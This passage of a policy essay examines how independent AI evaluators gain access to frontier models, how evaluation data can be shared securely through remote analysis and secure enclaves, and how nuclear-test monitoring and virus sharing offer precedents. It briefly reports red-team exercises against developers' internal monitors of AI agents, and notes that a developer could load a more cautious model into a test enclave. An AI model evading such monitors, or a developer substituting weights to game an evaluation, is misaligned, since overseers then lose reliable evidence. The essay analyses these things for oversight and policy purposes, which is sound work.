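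METR also reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could probably pay to use public models. But nobody sells access to unreleased ones. Developers' leverage over METR therefore comes from controlling that access rather than from money, and paying auditors from a levy would not change that.

Contracts can limit the damage. For METR's first *Frontier Risk Report*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and see unpublished evidence. backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* reproduces the terms. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide which confidential evidence appeared in the public version but had no editorial control. METR could publish a conclusion that a company disliked, though the company could still withhold the evidence that would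 persuade a sceptical reader.

Evaluators can partly make up for redactions by reading the full document and saying publicly whether the deletions are reasonable, as METR has done with one of Anthropic's risk reports. In its first standard, the AI Evaluator Forum also asks evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, limits on their access and restrictions on what they may publish. These disclosures let a foreign government judge how far to trust the result, though the restrictions remain.

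METR's work shows that an evaluator that depends on a company for access can still find fault with it. One METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents inside the company, and another did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, a safety research group. Both found new weaknesses, and METR published accounts of the exercises in March and October 2026. The record is encouraging but incomplete, because outsiders cannot know how many studies companies refused or evaluators never proposed for fear of losing access.

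That fear is reasonable. Even Britain's institute, with its public money and long record, did not get access to Mythos 5.1 before release, and a small non-profit has less bargaining power.

METR said in an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, that it had not meant to claim that it audited anyone or provided meaningful oversight. Brundage and colleagues nevertheless count its 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. METR's work in 2026 covered more of what goes on inside companies, a step towards AAL-2.

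Because it has this access, METR must also keep secrets from everyone else. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. A Kenyan ministry, for example, could not expect to hear about a dangerous result before METR's other staff did.

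A legal right of access, such as the European Commission has under the AI Act, is the surest way to end evaluators' dependence on developers' goodwill. The Commission could appoint METR, which already gives the Commission's AI Office technical help, as one of its experts. METR might hesitate to accept, because the developer it examined could then stop inviting it to run voluntary tests.

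## Security and commercial secrecy: what can be shared, with whom and by what means

An evaluator with a legal right to a developer's records could still do damage by passing them on. Developers and their governments give five main reasons for keeping data about AI models secret: theft of model weights, help to attackers, copying by rivals, trade secrets and users' privacy. Each reason applies to only some of the data. For example, the risk of theft is a reason to protect a model's weights, but not to withhold its failure rate in Swahili.

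### Theft of weights and help to attackers

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model, remove its safeguards and hand out copies that nobody can recall. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* lists theft of weights as a possible result of a successful attack on an AI system, and describes a joint research programme on preventing it.

Sharing weights under restrictions has failed at least once. In February 2023 Meta gave its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for it, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online. It is harder to show that the leak did harm, since Meta itself published the weights of the next version that July. Today's frontier models are much better at hacking, so a leak of their weights would probably do more damage.

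Security is a reason to keep a model's weights and the details of a company's defences secret. Belfield suggests that a company say publicly whether its security is good enough to meet its commitments, and tell its home government the rest, including which of the five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND it has reached. Nearly everybody gains when a developer guards its weights well, including its competitors and the states that a stolen model might be used against.

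Sharing some other data could help attackers: test questions about weapons or hacking, successful ways round a model's safeguards, and unrepaired flaws. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from ISED, the Canadian government department that houses the country's AI safety institute, sorts findings by audience. The public should learn how evaluators built and checked a hazardous dataset, perhaps with some invented examples in place of the real questions. Governments and other trusted bodies can have more information, and developers need the full details of a weakness to fix it.

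Some of this already happens. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes voluntary work in which the British institute looks for weaknesses in models from Anthropic and OpenAI and helps strengthen their safeguards. Developers restrict access to their models' abilities as well as to information. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to limit the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers at first.

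The case for secrecy is strongest when a flaw is specific and still open, and it weakens once the developer has repaired the flaw. But a developer that can keep a flaw secret indefinitely has less reason to repair it quickly, so security researchers often give a software maker a set period, commonly 90 days, before they publish.

### The cryptography findings of 2026

These principles are hard to apply when the flaw is in mathematics that the whole world uses, as a current dispute shows. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described improved attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither finding affected any system in use, so Anthropic could publish at little risk.

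On 2 December three US government bodies, including the National Security Agency, announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had told the US government, consulted it on what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. They are not publishing their methods.

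The government may have gone further than asking for discretion. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this line of research, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal it. Faisal (2026) writes in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that, according to the *New York Times*, the NSA also wanted to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The NSA has since disputed these reports (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

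Outsiders have little information to judge the danger by. In its own notice, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat", but in its joint statement with the two other bodies it saw no immediate and widespread threat, as The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out. Experts who spoke to Geller for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026) knew of no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. This is compatible with VandeHei's account, in which the companies have not broken encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power.

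Publication would not settle every doubt either. The cryptographer Matthew Green's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that a complete attack is easy to verify, because anyone can run the code. A finding that only makes an attack somewhat faster is harder to verify, because a computer can check the proof but an expert still has to check that the theorem is the right one.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) accepts careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. Goldwasser argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject. But events support her argument, since two companies found weaknesses independently and Google, according to VandeHei, made similar but lesser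 progress. If three American companies made this progress within months of each other, secrecy may not delay others for long.

Secrecy gives defenders everywhere some time to replace weak systems, but it also gives the US government an intelligence advantage. The NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, and it now knows of weaknesses in systems that other governments still use. No published evidence shows that it has exploited them, but other governments have an obvious reason to wonder whether it has. The companies' statement mentions reports only to the US government.

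Kenya's central bank can protect itself without knowing the method. It can move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer family of encryption standards based on different mathematics, which NIST has already published. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. But their statement does not name the affected algorithms, so the bank cannot tell which of its systems to replace first. Naming the algorithms in confidence to other countries' cybersecurity agencies would solve much of this problem, but more people would then be in a position to leak them.

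### Distillation by rivals

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

In talks in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use forbid customers from using it to build competing models. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor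 among several.

The accusation does not justify withholding evaluation results, because nobody can train a model on a failure rate. Graded transcripts are somewhat useful for training, but a company that wants to distil a public model can buy millions of answers through the ordinary interface, so it has little need for a thousand more from an evaluator. The risk is greater with data that developers normally hide, such as a model's full written reasoning or its word probabilities, because each answer then reveals much more about how the model works. Developers therefore have a fair case for limiting bulk copies of this grey-box data.

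American developers gain most from restrictions on distillation, which protect their expensive investment, and the US government gains a longer lead over China. Non-host states might lose. Moonshot publishes the weights of models such as Kimi K3, so any government with enough hardware can examine them in full. If distillation helped improve those models, preventing it would leave small evaluators with weaker models to study, though there might also be fewer dangerous models.

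Distillation is one of several worries about sharing with a rival. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) notes that some safety techniques also make models more capable, and that tests for weapons-related abilities can reveal what a government knows about weapons. A rival could also plant a hidden weakness in jointly built software. The paper concludes that methods for verifying claims about AI, and shared protocols, may be among the safer subjects for cooperation.

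There is a precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of a device that prevents unauthorised nuclear detonation. Both sides wanted fewer accidents, and the device was simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. An agreed method for grading dangerous answers from AI models would probably meet the same two conditions.

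### What trade-secret law protects

A developer that cannot point to a security risk may still call its data a trade secret. Under the EU's trade-secret directive of 2016, information qualifies if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property has nearly the same definition and binds the United States, China and Kenya.

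Trade secret law forbids people to obtain or disclose a secret improperly, for example by breaking into a computer or breaking a promise of confidentiality. It does not stop them from discovering the secret independently, or from learning it by studying a product they lawfully have, unless a contract forbids that. A health ministry that puts a thousand questions to a public chatbot takes no trade secret, though the developer's terms of use may limit how the ministry uses the answers.

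Some data about AI clearly fits the definition. Belfield reviews what developers know before a training run and finds a plausible commercial objection to sharing most of it. The dates of the run could help a competitor time its own release, and the amount of computation reveals the developer's costs. A company may have paid a great deal for a dataset that its rivals do not know exists. The location of a large computing cluster has a weaker claim to secrecy, because its power supply is often visible from satellites.

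Companies are also alleged to keep datasets secret because openness could reveal copyrighted material and help people to sue them, as Belfield mentions. In a transparency index run by Stanford researchers, Google scored zero on a question about how it acquires its data after answering that it used "most of these industry methods".

The claim that a bad test result is a trade secret is doubtful. If a model gives dangerous answers to 4% of Swahili health questions, a competitor can hardly use that figure to build a better model. The company may lose customers when people hear of it, but then the secret is valuable because customers do not know about the problem. A developer has a stronger case for keeping its test method secret.

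Regulators can override a valid trade secret by requiring the company to show them the information in confidence, which leaves the secret mostly intact, or by publishing it, which destroys the secret. The EU Trade Secrets Directive prevents neither, since it does not affect laws that require disclosure to the authorities or the public in the public interest. One such law is the Digital Services Act, under which a company can object to disclosure by citing trade secrets, but a regulator makes the decision.

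In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice upheld the European Medicines Agency's decision to release a clinical trial report that the manufacturer, PTC Therapeutics, wanted to keep confidential. The company had argued in effect that the whole report was secret, but the court expected it to show how releasing particular passages would cause harm. The same rule would be useful for AI developers' safety reports.

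American law protects companies more, because the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes and the Supreme Court has held that a trade secret can be property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide safety data, the court held that disclosure could be a taking if the law had promised confidentiality when the company submitted its data, but not if the company knew then that the law allowed disclosure. An AI regulator would therefore do well to state what it may publish before it collects any data.

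### Questions that travel to the data

Users' privacy, the last of the five reasons, applies to real conversations and detailed usage records, but not to questions that evaluators wrote or a model's answers to them. There is good evidence that sharing real conversations and usage records can harm users, because people tell chatbots things that could identify and embarrass them. Users benefit most from the protection, but a company may also use privacy as a convenient reason not to share a simple count, which it could publish with a little random noise added.

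Researchers have developed ways to get such counts without seeing the conversations. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* describes systems that protect each device's data until software has combined it into a total. A more flexible method is to leave the data with the company and send the researcher's code there.

SafeInsights, an education research system under development in the United States, follows this second approach. *A Case Study Reexamining the Cold-Start Problem in Knowledge Tracing Models* (Zhang, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. Researchers first get documentation and a synthetic dataset with the same columns as the real one but invented contents. They write their analysis, test it on the synthetic data, and submit the code to the company that runs the learning platform. The company's staff review the code, run it on the real records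 inside a protected environment, and check the combined results before sending them back.

A health ministry could use the same steps to count Swahili conversations about malaria:

1. The developer gives the ministry an invented table with columns for month, country, language and topic.
2. The ministry writes a short program that selects Kenya, Swahili and malaria, and counts the matching rows for each month.
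3. The developer's staff read the program to make sure that it returns only counts.
4. They run it on the real table, which stays on the company's computers.
5. They check that no count is small enough to identify anyone, and send the ministry twelve numbers.

Zhang and colleagues tested a workflow of this kind on 390,509 answers from 4,743 students, and designed it to return performance figures but no student records. Because they used a public dataset, the test shows that researchers can prepare such an analysis, but not how well a company would review and run it. They also favour the method because records are often years old by the time a platform has removed identifying details and released a dataset. For AI, a delay of that length would span several generations of models.

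### How an enclave keeps two secrets

Remote analysis protects the developer's data, but it lets the developer see the researcher's code. If that code contains a test, the questions may leak into the developer's training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models. The evaluator could instead ask for the model's weights and run the test privately, but developers almost never agree to share them.

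A secure enclave can hide both a model's weights from the tester and the test questions from the developer. The protection relies on secret numbers that the manufacturer builds into each chip. The chip uses them to derive a private key for signing messages, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. When an enclave starts, the chip also creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt the enclave's memory. Even the computer's owner cannot read that memory, and the key disappears when the enclave stops.

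The chip also calculates a fingerprint, or hash, of the software in the enclave. Changing the software at all changes the fingerprint. The test then goes roughly as follows:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a test, and one of them rents the enclave. Whoever does so can switch it off but has no other special power over it.
2. Each asks the enclave for a signed report of its software's fingerprints. The request includes a new random number, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a current one.
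3. Each compares the fingerprints with those of the software they agreed on. If the source code is public, a doubtful party can rebuild the software and calculate the fingerprints independently.
4. The developer sends the weights and the evaluator sends the questions, both encrypted, directly into the enclave.
5. Each reviews the other's code. A party may black out the parts that contain secrets, provided that those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
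6. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test, sends the results to whoever they agreed should have them, and shuts down.

Under this arrangement, the evaluator still has to trust that the chip's manufacturer and the owner of the computer are not working together against it. According to Trask and colleagues, the encryption slows the computation by less than 5%.

### The pilots

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops free software called PySyft for this kind of work, first tried it on AI evaluation with Anthropic and the British institute in 2024. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a rehearsal with no secret material. It used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's own model, and five rows from a public biology dataset in place of the institute's questions.

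The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. The computers took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that to transfer the files, run the test and return the results, so people spent about 96% of the time agreeing on what to run. The pilot also left the design of the model visible to the researcher. In larger groups of chips, the timing of messages between chips might reveal something about the model, which the team left for later research.

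Two tests with real secrets followed in 2026, and Google announced them in August. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) present them in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* as a way to increase trust in benchmark results. In the first, AVERI tested Google's closed model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm, using questions from MLCommons that no model had processed before. Only AVERI could decrypt the questions and answers, and its staff graded the answers. In the second, Singapore's AI safety institute used its own questions about content that is harmful in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* confirms that Google could not see the questions or answers and that neither evaluator could see the weights.

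A non-host state tested a closed American model without showing the company its questions. An evaluator in Nairobi could in principle do the same, without Google having to trust it with the weights. However, Trask and colleagues report no scores, so the pilots are evidence that the method works but don't show whether the model is safe.

Google also had a larger role than the ideal design allows. Some of its code was too hard to rewrite with public components, so AVERI accepted that it could not inspect all of it. Google owned the cloud computers, and its services signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. The evaluators therefore still had to trust Google where the design is supposed to make trust unnecessary. Using another company's cloud and an independent verifier would be an obvious improvement.

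Scale is another limit. The model ran on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, whereas Kimi K3 needs about 18 such chips just to hold its weights. Trask and colleagues expect frontier models to require linked enclaves. They say legal agreements and code reviews now delay the work more than hardware does. NIST has begun its own collaboration with OpenMined, which is meant to inform voluntary standards. Common contracts and review rules would probably help small institutes most.

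OpenMined has also worked on recommendation algorithms, the software that determines what a social network shows each user. New Zealand and France launched the Christchurch Call after the 2019 attacks on two mosques in Christchurch, to bring governments and technology companies together against terrorist content online. The Call's project on algorithms aimed to let independent researchers study how recommendations affect people without copying users' records, and OpenMined announced a partnership with Microsoft to work on it. The design is close to remote analysis because the platform keeps the records and researchers send their questions to it.

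The project is weaker evidence than the tests on Gemini, because an announced partnership is not a finding about any algorithm. It also raises a question about independence, since OpenMined names the Christchurch Call, Microsoft, Twitter and Meta among PySyft's early backers. PySyft's public source code eases that concern, because sceptics can examine the software regardless of who funded it.

### What gets out and what goes in

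An enclave restricts who can see the model and the test inside it, but the results have to leave, and they always carry some information. A score on 1,000 questions can take only 1,001 values, which is about ten bits, or as much information as the answers to ten yes-or-no questions. That is far too little to reconstruct the model or the test. A thousand full answers contain hundreds of thousands of words and often reveal the questions too. The parties therefore have to decide who gets the transcripts as well as who may enter the enclave.

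Repeated requests can also reveal information that no single request would. Two counts may each be harmless, but if they differ only by one person's records, subtracting one from the other reveals something about that person. Somebody therefore has to keep track of everything that has left the enclave. The random noise that companies add to their statistics offers some protection.

The company also chooses which weights to load into the enclave. The signed report proves which software ran, but because the weights are secret, it does not by itself prove that they belong to the model customers use. The company could load a more cautious version. Even the right weights might behave differently in the enclave than in the public product, which adds standing instructions and filters.

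Two checks would make substitution harder. The evaluator could put some unimportant questions to both the enclave and the public product and compare the answers. The developer could also publish a fingerprint of the weights, which the enclave would compare with the weights it had loaded. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running safety benchmarks in secure hardware so that others can verify what ran, and users can also confirm that they are talking to a service inside such hardware. A developer that served customers from such hardware could prove to them that they were using the tested model.

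No such check exists for usage data. If a company leaves a million conversations out of a table, a program that works correctly will still return the wrong count, and the ministry will not notice. An auditor who can examine the original records has to check for such omissions.

Enclaves could eventually give evaluators deeper access as well. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) discuss how evaluators could study a model's internal workings remotely without exposing either side's secrets. The evaluator's code could examine the calculations inside the model and send out only a summary. The Gemini pilots did not include this kind of access.

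### Sorting one evaluation file

Suppose Kenya's AI safety institute tests a closed model with 1,000 health questions in Swahili and 100 questions about pathogens. It finds 40 dangerous health answers. In the course of the work it also discovers a flaw in the developer's website that exposes other users' conversations. The developer has allowed some study of the model's internal calculations. The institute could divide the file like this:

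| Part of the file | Who gets it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, margins of error, model version and settings | The public | They help users and buyers, and give attackers and rivals almost nothing |
| 100 of the health questions, with answers | The public | Readers can judge whether the test was fair |
| The other 900 health questions, with answers | Approved experts | Publication would let developers train on them |
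| Word probabilities and internal calculations | Approved experts, inside an enclave | Bulk copies could help a rival to distil the model |
| The pathogen questions, with answers | Governments with a need for them | They could help someone to cause harm |
| The unrepaired flaw | Governments and the developer, until the repair | The developer needs the details, and so would an attacker |
| Model weights and users' names | Withheld from everyone outside the company | Evaluators can do their work without them |

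The public score should come with its uncertainty. If a model gives 40 dangerous answers in 1,000, its rate is 4%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 5.4%. ISED recommends reporting such intervals in almost every evaluation, because two models with slightly different scores may not really differ.

The table keeps questions and answers together because a transcript usually reveals the question. ISED also warns against releasing too many questions, since a developer can use them to generate similar ones for training. It doesn't specify what share to release, so holding back 900 of 1,000 is a cautious choice. The developer should not be among the approved experts who see the withheld questions.

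The people who approve experts need written criteria, or approval will depend on whom they already know. A Tanzanian university hospital with no record in AI research has a better reason to read the malaria answers than many well-known laboratories do. If it has no enclave of its own, it could send an analysis to Kenya's.

The meaning of "governments" matters most for the two restricted rows. Under the companies' Seoul commitments, trusted actors include a developer's home government, which here would be the United States. ISED's example of a trustworthy recipient is any member of the international network of evaluators, which also includes Kenya, Singapore and France. If an American institute had run the same test, the Seoul approach would allow it to withhold the pathogen results from Kenya, while under ISED's approach Kenya would at least be eligible to receive them.

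## Data shared between states on nuclear tests and on viruses

Governments had to decide which other governments to trust with sensitive data long before AI. Flu laboratories have exchanged virus samples since the 1950s, and since the 1990s states have been building a shared network to detect nuclear explosions. A small state can learn of a large explosion from the nuclear network almost as quickly as a great power can. Virus sharing has gone less smoothly, and countries have argued for 20 years about who benefits from it.

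### How the test-ban network works

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It has 187 signatories but is not in force, because it still needs ratification by nine particular states, including the United States and China. The treaty's organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, already runs the monitoring network, which had 307 certified facilities out of a planned 337 in February 2026, according to the CTBTO (2026).

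Seismic stations record vibrations in the ground, hydroacoustic stations record sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations record very low-pitched sound in the air. These stations can locate an explosion but cannot prove that it was nuclear. For that, the network has radionuclide stations, which sample the air for radioactive particles and gas.

According to the CTBTO's *International Data Centre*, stations send their signals to Vienna with time stamps and digital signatures that would reveal tampering. Software looks for unusual signals at each station, works out which signals from different stations came from the same event, and sends member states a list of events within an hour. Longer lists follow at four and six hours, as more stations contribute data. Analysts then correct the automatic results and issue a reviewed bulletin within two days.

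Evidence of radioactivity takes longer to arrive because it may be days or weeks before the wind carries gas to a station. Detecting the gas doesn't show where it came from, so analysts use weather data to trace the air's path backwards.

Member states have a right to all of this. A government can take every raw reading, only the bulletins, or its own selection, according to the CTBTO's *Data Processing at the International Data Centre*. The centre leaves each state to decide whether an event was a nuclear test.

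### North Korea's test of September 2017

North Korea, which has never signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, set off its largest nuclear explosion to date on 3 September 2017, underground. The CTBTO's *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2017) records the data that member states received.

| Time after the explosion | What member states received |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Readings from the stations |
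| About one hour | First automatic analysis |
| Four and six hours | More refined automatic results |
| Two days | Reviewed bulletin based on 131 seismic stations, with the location narrowed to 109 square kilometres |
| Nearly eight months | Confirmation that the network had found no radioactivity |

A country with no satellites and only a few seismometers could therefore learn within about an hour that a large event had occurred at North Korea's test site. Two days later it knew the location to within an area about the size of Paris. This was easily precise enough to guide an on-site inspection, which the treaty allows to cover up to 1,000 square kilometres. The country also learned that a smaller event eight and a half minutes after the first was not an explosion, and was probably the collapse of the underground cavity.

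Without detecting radioactivity, the network could not prove that the explosion was nuclear. It had detected radioactive xenon, a gas that nuclear explosions release, after North Korea's tests in 2006 and 2013, though in 2013 this took about 55 days. But member states had seismic data on the 2013 test before North Korea announced it, according to the CTBTO's *DPRK nuclear tests*.

The centre reports an event's time, place, depth and magnitude, but states have to work out the power of the bomb from these. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, estimated in *Large nuclear test in North Korea on 3 September 2017* (2017) that the bomb had a power of 120 kilotons, eight times that of the Hiroshima bomb, based on a magnitude of 5.8. The CTBTO later revised its own magnitude estimate from 5.8 to 6.1. In the usual formulas, magnitude rises by about 0.75 for each tenfold increase in power, so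 a revision of that size multiplies the estimated power by about two and a half. A foreign ministry without a seismologist could easily miss how much the estimate had changed.

### Who uses the data

The CTBTO encourages each member to set up a national data centre, usually at an earthquake institute or radiation agency, and helps install the software. It also trains analysts, including one from the Solomon Islands (CTBTO account of a training course). Since 2022 it has run a programme to help every signatory use the data and to provide equipment to the least developed countries (the CTBTO's *National Data Centres-for-All Initiative*).

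The network connects more than 100 national data centres and tsunami warning centres, while the treaty has 187 signatories. This suggests that a fair number of signatories make little use of their right to the data, which would explain why the CTBTO started a programme to reach them. The number of centres is only a rough guide to how many states use the data, because it combines two kinds of centre and governments can also get data through a secure account.

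Scientists outside government have no such right. NTI's *Nuclear Testing*, a tutorial from an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, reports that member states disagreed strongly about whether anyone should use the data for other purposes. The network detected the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed more than 200,000 people, but no arrangement then existed for sharing the data. The disaster helped persuade member states to allow some civil uses.

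Researchers can now apply for particular datasets and access the archive online through the virtual Data Exploitation Centre. Giving them access also improves the monitoring, according to *CTBTO International Monitoring System Data for Science*. Someone who studies whales, for instance, helps analysts recognise signals that don't come from explosions.

### The alleged Chinese test of 2020

The network is much less help with small explosions. On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, a senior American official, accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test at its Lop Nur site on 22 June 2020. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that China called the accusation groundless. The evidence Washington released was a magnitude 2.75 tremor recorded in Kazakhstan, about 450 miles from Lop Nur.

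The CTBTO confirmed its stations had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart. But the network can identify only explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these events were far below that. The organisation said nobody could be confident about their cause from its data alone. NORSAR found a signal that either an explosion or an earthquake could have produced, and it could neither confirm nor refute the American claim.

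DiNanno also alleged that China had muffled the explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Liang cites an estimate by the US National Academies that this can make an explosion in rock look 20 to 40 times smaller. A 400-tonne explosion would then look like one of 10 to 20 tonnes. The treaty provides ways to investigate such disputes, but states can use them only once the treaty is in force.

The United States may know more about China's alleged 2020 nuclear test than it has released. In NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, an American official declined to say whether there was further intelligence. Rodgers and Bermudez found nothing conclusive in commercial satellite images, but they note that American intelligence agencies have many more sources (*Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*). According to PISM (2026),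 a Polish research institute, outsiders cannot rule out a misreading of the evidence unless the United States declassifies its reports in full.

The shared network closed most of the gap between states for a huge explosion in 2017 but little of it for a faint tremor in 2020. Even in the harder case, other governments did not have to choose between the American and Chinese accounts, because two bodies with their own readings had said the evidence was inconclusive. Scientists can also reopen the question. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) re-examines that day's activity by comparing the shapes of seismic waves.

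### Indonesia's refusal and the influenza framework

Flu viruses change constantly, so vaccine makers need recent samples. National laboratories send them to a network coordinated by the World Health Organization (WHO), which passes suitable strains on to manufacturers. The H5N1 strain of bird flu was killing people in Indonesia when the country stopped sending its samples around the end of 2006. It defended the refusal throughout 2007. An Australian company had begun developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain without asking Indonesia, and Indonesia expected that its people would be unable to get or afford such a vaccine in a pandemic.

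Withholding the samples endangered everyone, including Indonesians, because other laboratories could not check whether the virus was becoming better at spreading between people. But it got other governments to negotiate. In 2011 WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, under which countries share flu viruses that might cause a pandemic, and companies that receive them sign contracts with WHO. A vaccine maker can promise, for example, to donate at least 10% of the pandemic vaccine it produces. Companies also pay a yearly contribution.

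There has been no flu pandemic since 2011, so companies' promises to supply vaccine are untested. A government could stop a factory on its territory from exporting the doses a company had promised. The contracts also cover physical samples but not genetic sequences, and companies have needed the samples less as laboratories have become better at working from a sequence alone.

### The dispute over GISAID

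At about the time Indonesia stopped sending samples to WHO, it agreed to share sequences through a new database called GISAID, whose system Indonesia's health minister called "fair and transparent", according to the online encyclopedia EncycloReader. GISAID opened in 2008 and has since become the largest database of viral sequences. Users have to identify themselves and may not pass the data on to people who have not accepted the terms, and contributors keep their rights in the data.

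These rules encourage countries to contribute, but they give GISAID a lot of control over users. In *Science*'s *Coronavirus sequence trove sparks frustration* (2021), a dozen scientists complained of an opaque process for getting access, unexplained interruptions and threatening legal letters. *Science* later reported that GISAID had cut off researchers who criticised it. GISAID denied this but promised to improve its governance, according to the South China Morning Post's *Global virus database GISAID pledges clarity on operations*.

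In October 2025 GISAID stopped updating the coronavirus data it supplied to several public tracking services, including Nextstrain, which builds family trees of viruses to show how new variants spread. GISAID's *Facts surrounding data-related complaints, 20 January 2026* (2026) gives its reasons for ending four such feeds. It accuses one user of sharing login details and another of publishing an interface that let people download the data anonymously. If true, these were serious breaches of the terms on which countries had contributed data. The document also alleges that a third user left a dashboard out of date for long periods.

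GISAID gives a weaker reason for ending Nextstrain's feed, which is that people had mostly stopped downloading some regional data packages Nextstrain prepared. Bedford and Neher (2026), in *Joint response to GISAID regarding termination of SARS-CoV-2 data feeds*, reply for Nextstrain that the packages were only a by-product of its work. GISAID also says that it offered to produce the trees itself to Nextstrain's specifications and that Nextstrain never followed up. That arrangement would have moved the analysis from independent scientists to the owner of the database.

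Nextstrain still publishes weekly trees based on open databases, but its trees based on GISAID data end on 1 October 2025. Nextstrain's *Interruption to GISAID-based SARS-CoV-2 sequence analyses* (2025) warns that losing such public tools makes it harder for people around the world to spot new variants. A large national health agency probably has the staff to build replacements, so smaller agencies lose the most.

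Think Global Health's *To finish the pandemic agreement, WHO needs a trustworthy viral database* argues that no international system should depend on an unaccountable private organisation, but also notes that the main alternative, open databases, has almost no governance and allows anonymous downloads. Governments that run databases can cut funding or block access during a political dispute. The article proposes a WHO-run database with open but traceable access.

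### The Pandemic Agreement's unfinished annex

WHO's members are now negotiating rules for dangerous pathogens in general, as they did for flu in the 2011 framework. They adopted a Pandemic Agreement in 2025, but it cannot take effect until they agree on an annex on access to pathogens and sharing benefits. In May 2026 they gave themselves another year to finish the annex. Talks in November ended without a text, and members still aim to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

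Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, compares the two main proposals. Both include a WHO-coordinated laboratory network, binding contracts, and a code attached to each sample to trace its origin and later use. Under the African countries' proposal, the country or region of origin would keep control of samples and raw data, and users would have to accept legal obligations early. The EU wants to build on existing laboratories and databases, with several kinds of access. The two sides also disagree about whether users must register and whether they may download raw data. An AI developer that lets outsiders analyse its records without copying them keeps much the same control as the African countries want over samples and data.

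More than 80 states have backed draft contracts that would make access conditional on sharing benefits from the start. The EU and other rich countries reply that strict obligations early in research would slow it down, burden small companies and lead some users to avoid the system.

Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, reports that African negotiators rejected "access by design and benefit by convenience" at the November talks. Pakistan argued that countries will share quickly if they can see what they get in return. Indonesia, nearly 20 years after its own refusal to share virus samples, said that no country wanted its response to the next pandemic to depend on charity.

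In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, a briefing for the non-profit Knowledge Ecology International, Love (2026) argues that poorer countries are relying on the wrong source of leverage, because companies can often get a virus or its sequence elsewhere and it is hard to prove which sequence they used. Love proposes that governments instead set conditions when they authorise or buy the resulting products. The argument is persuasive for a virus that has already spread to many countries, but less so in the first days of an outbreak, when one country may have the only samples.

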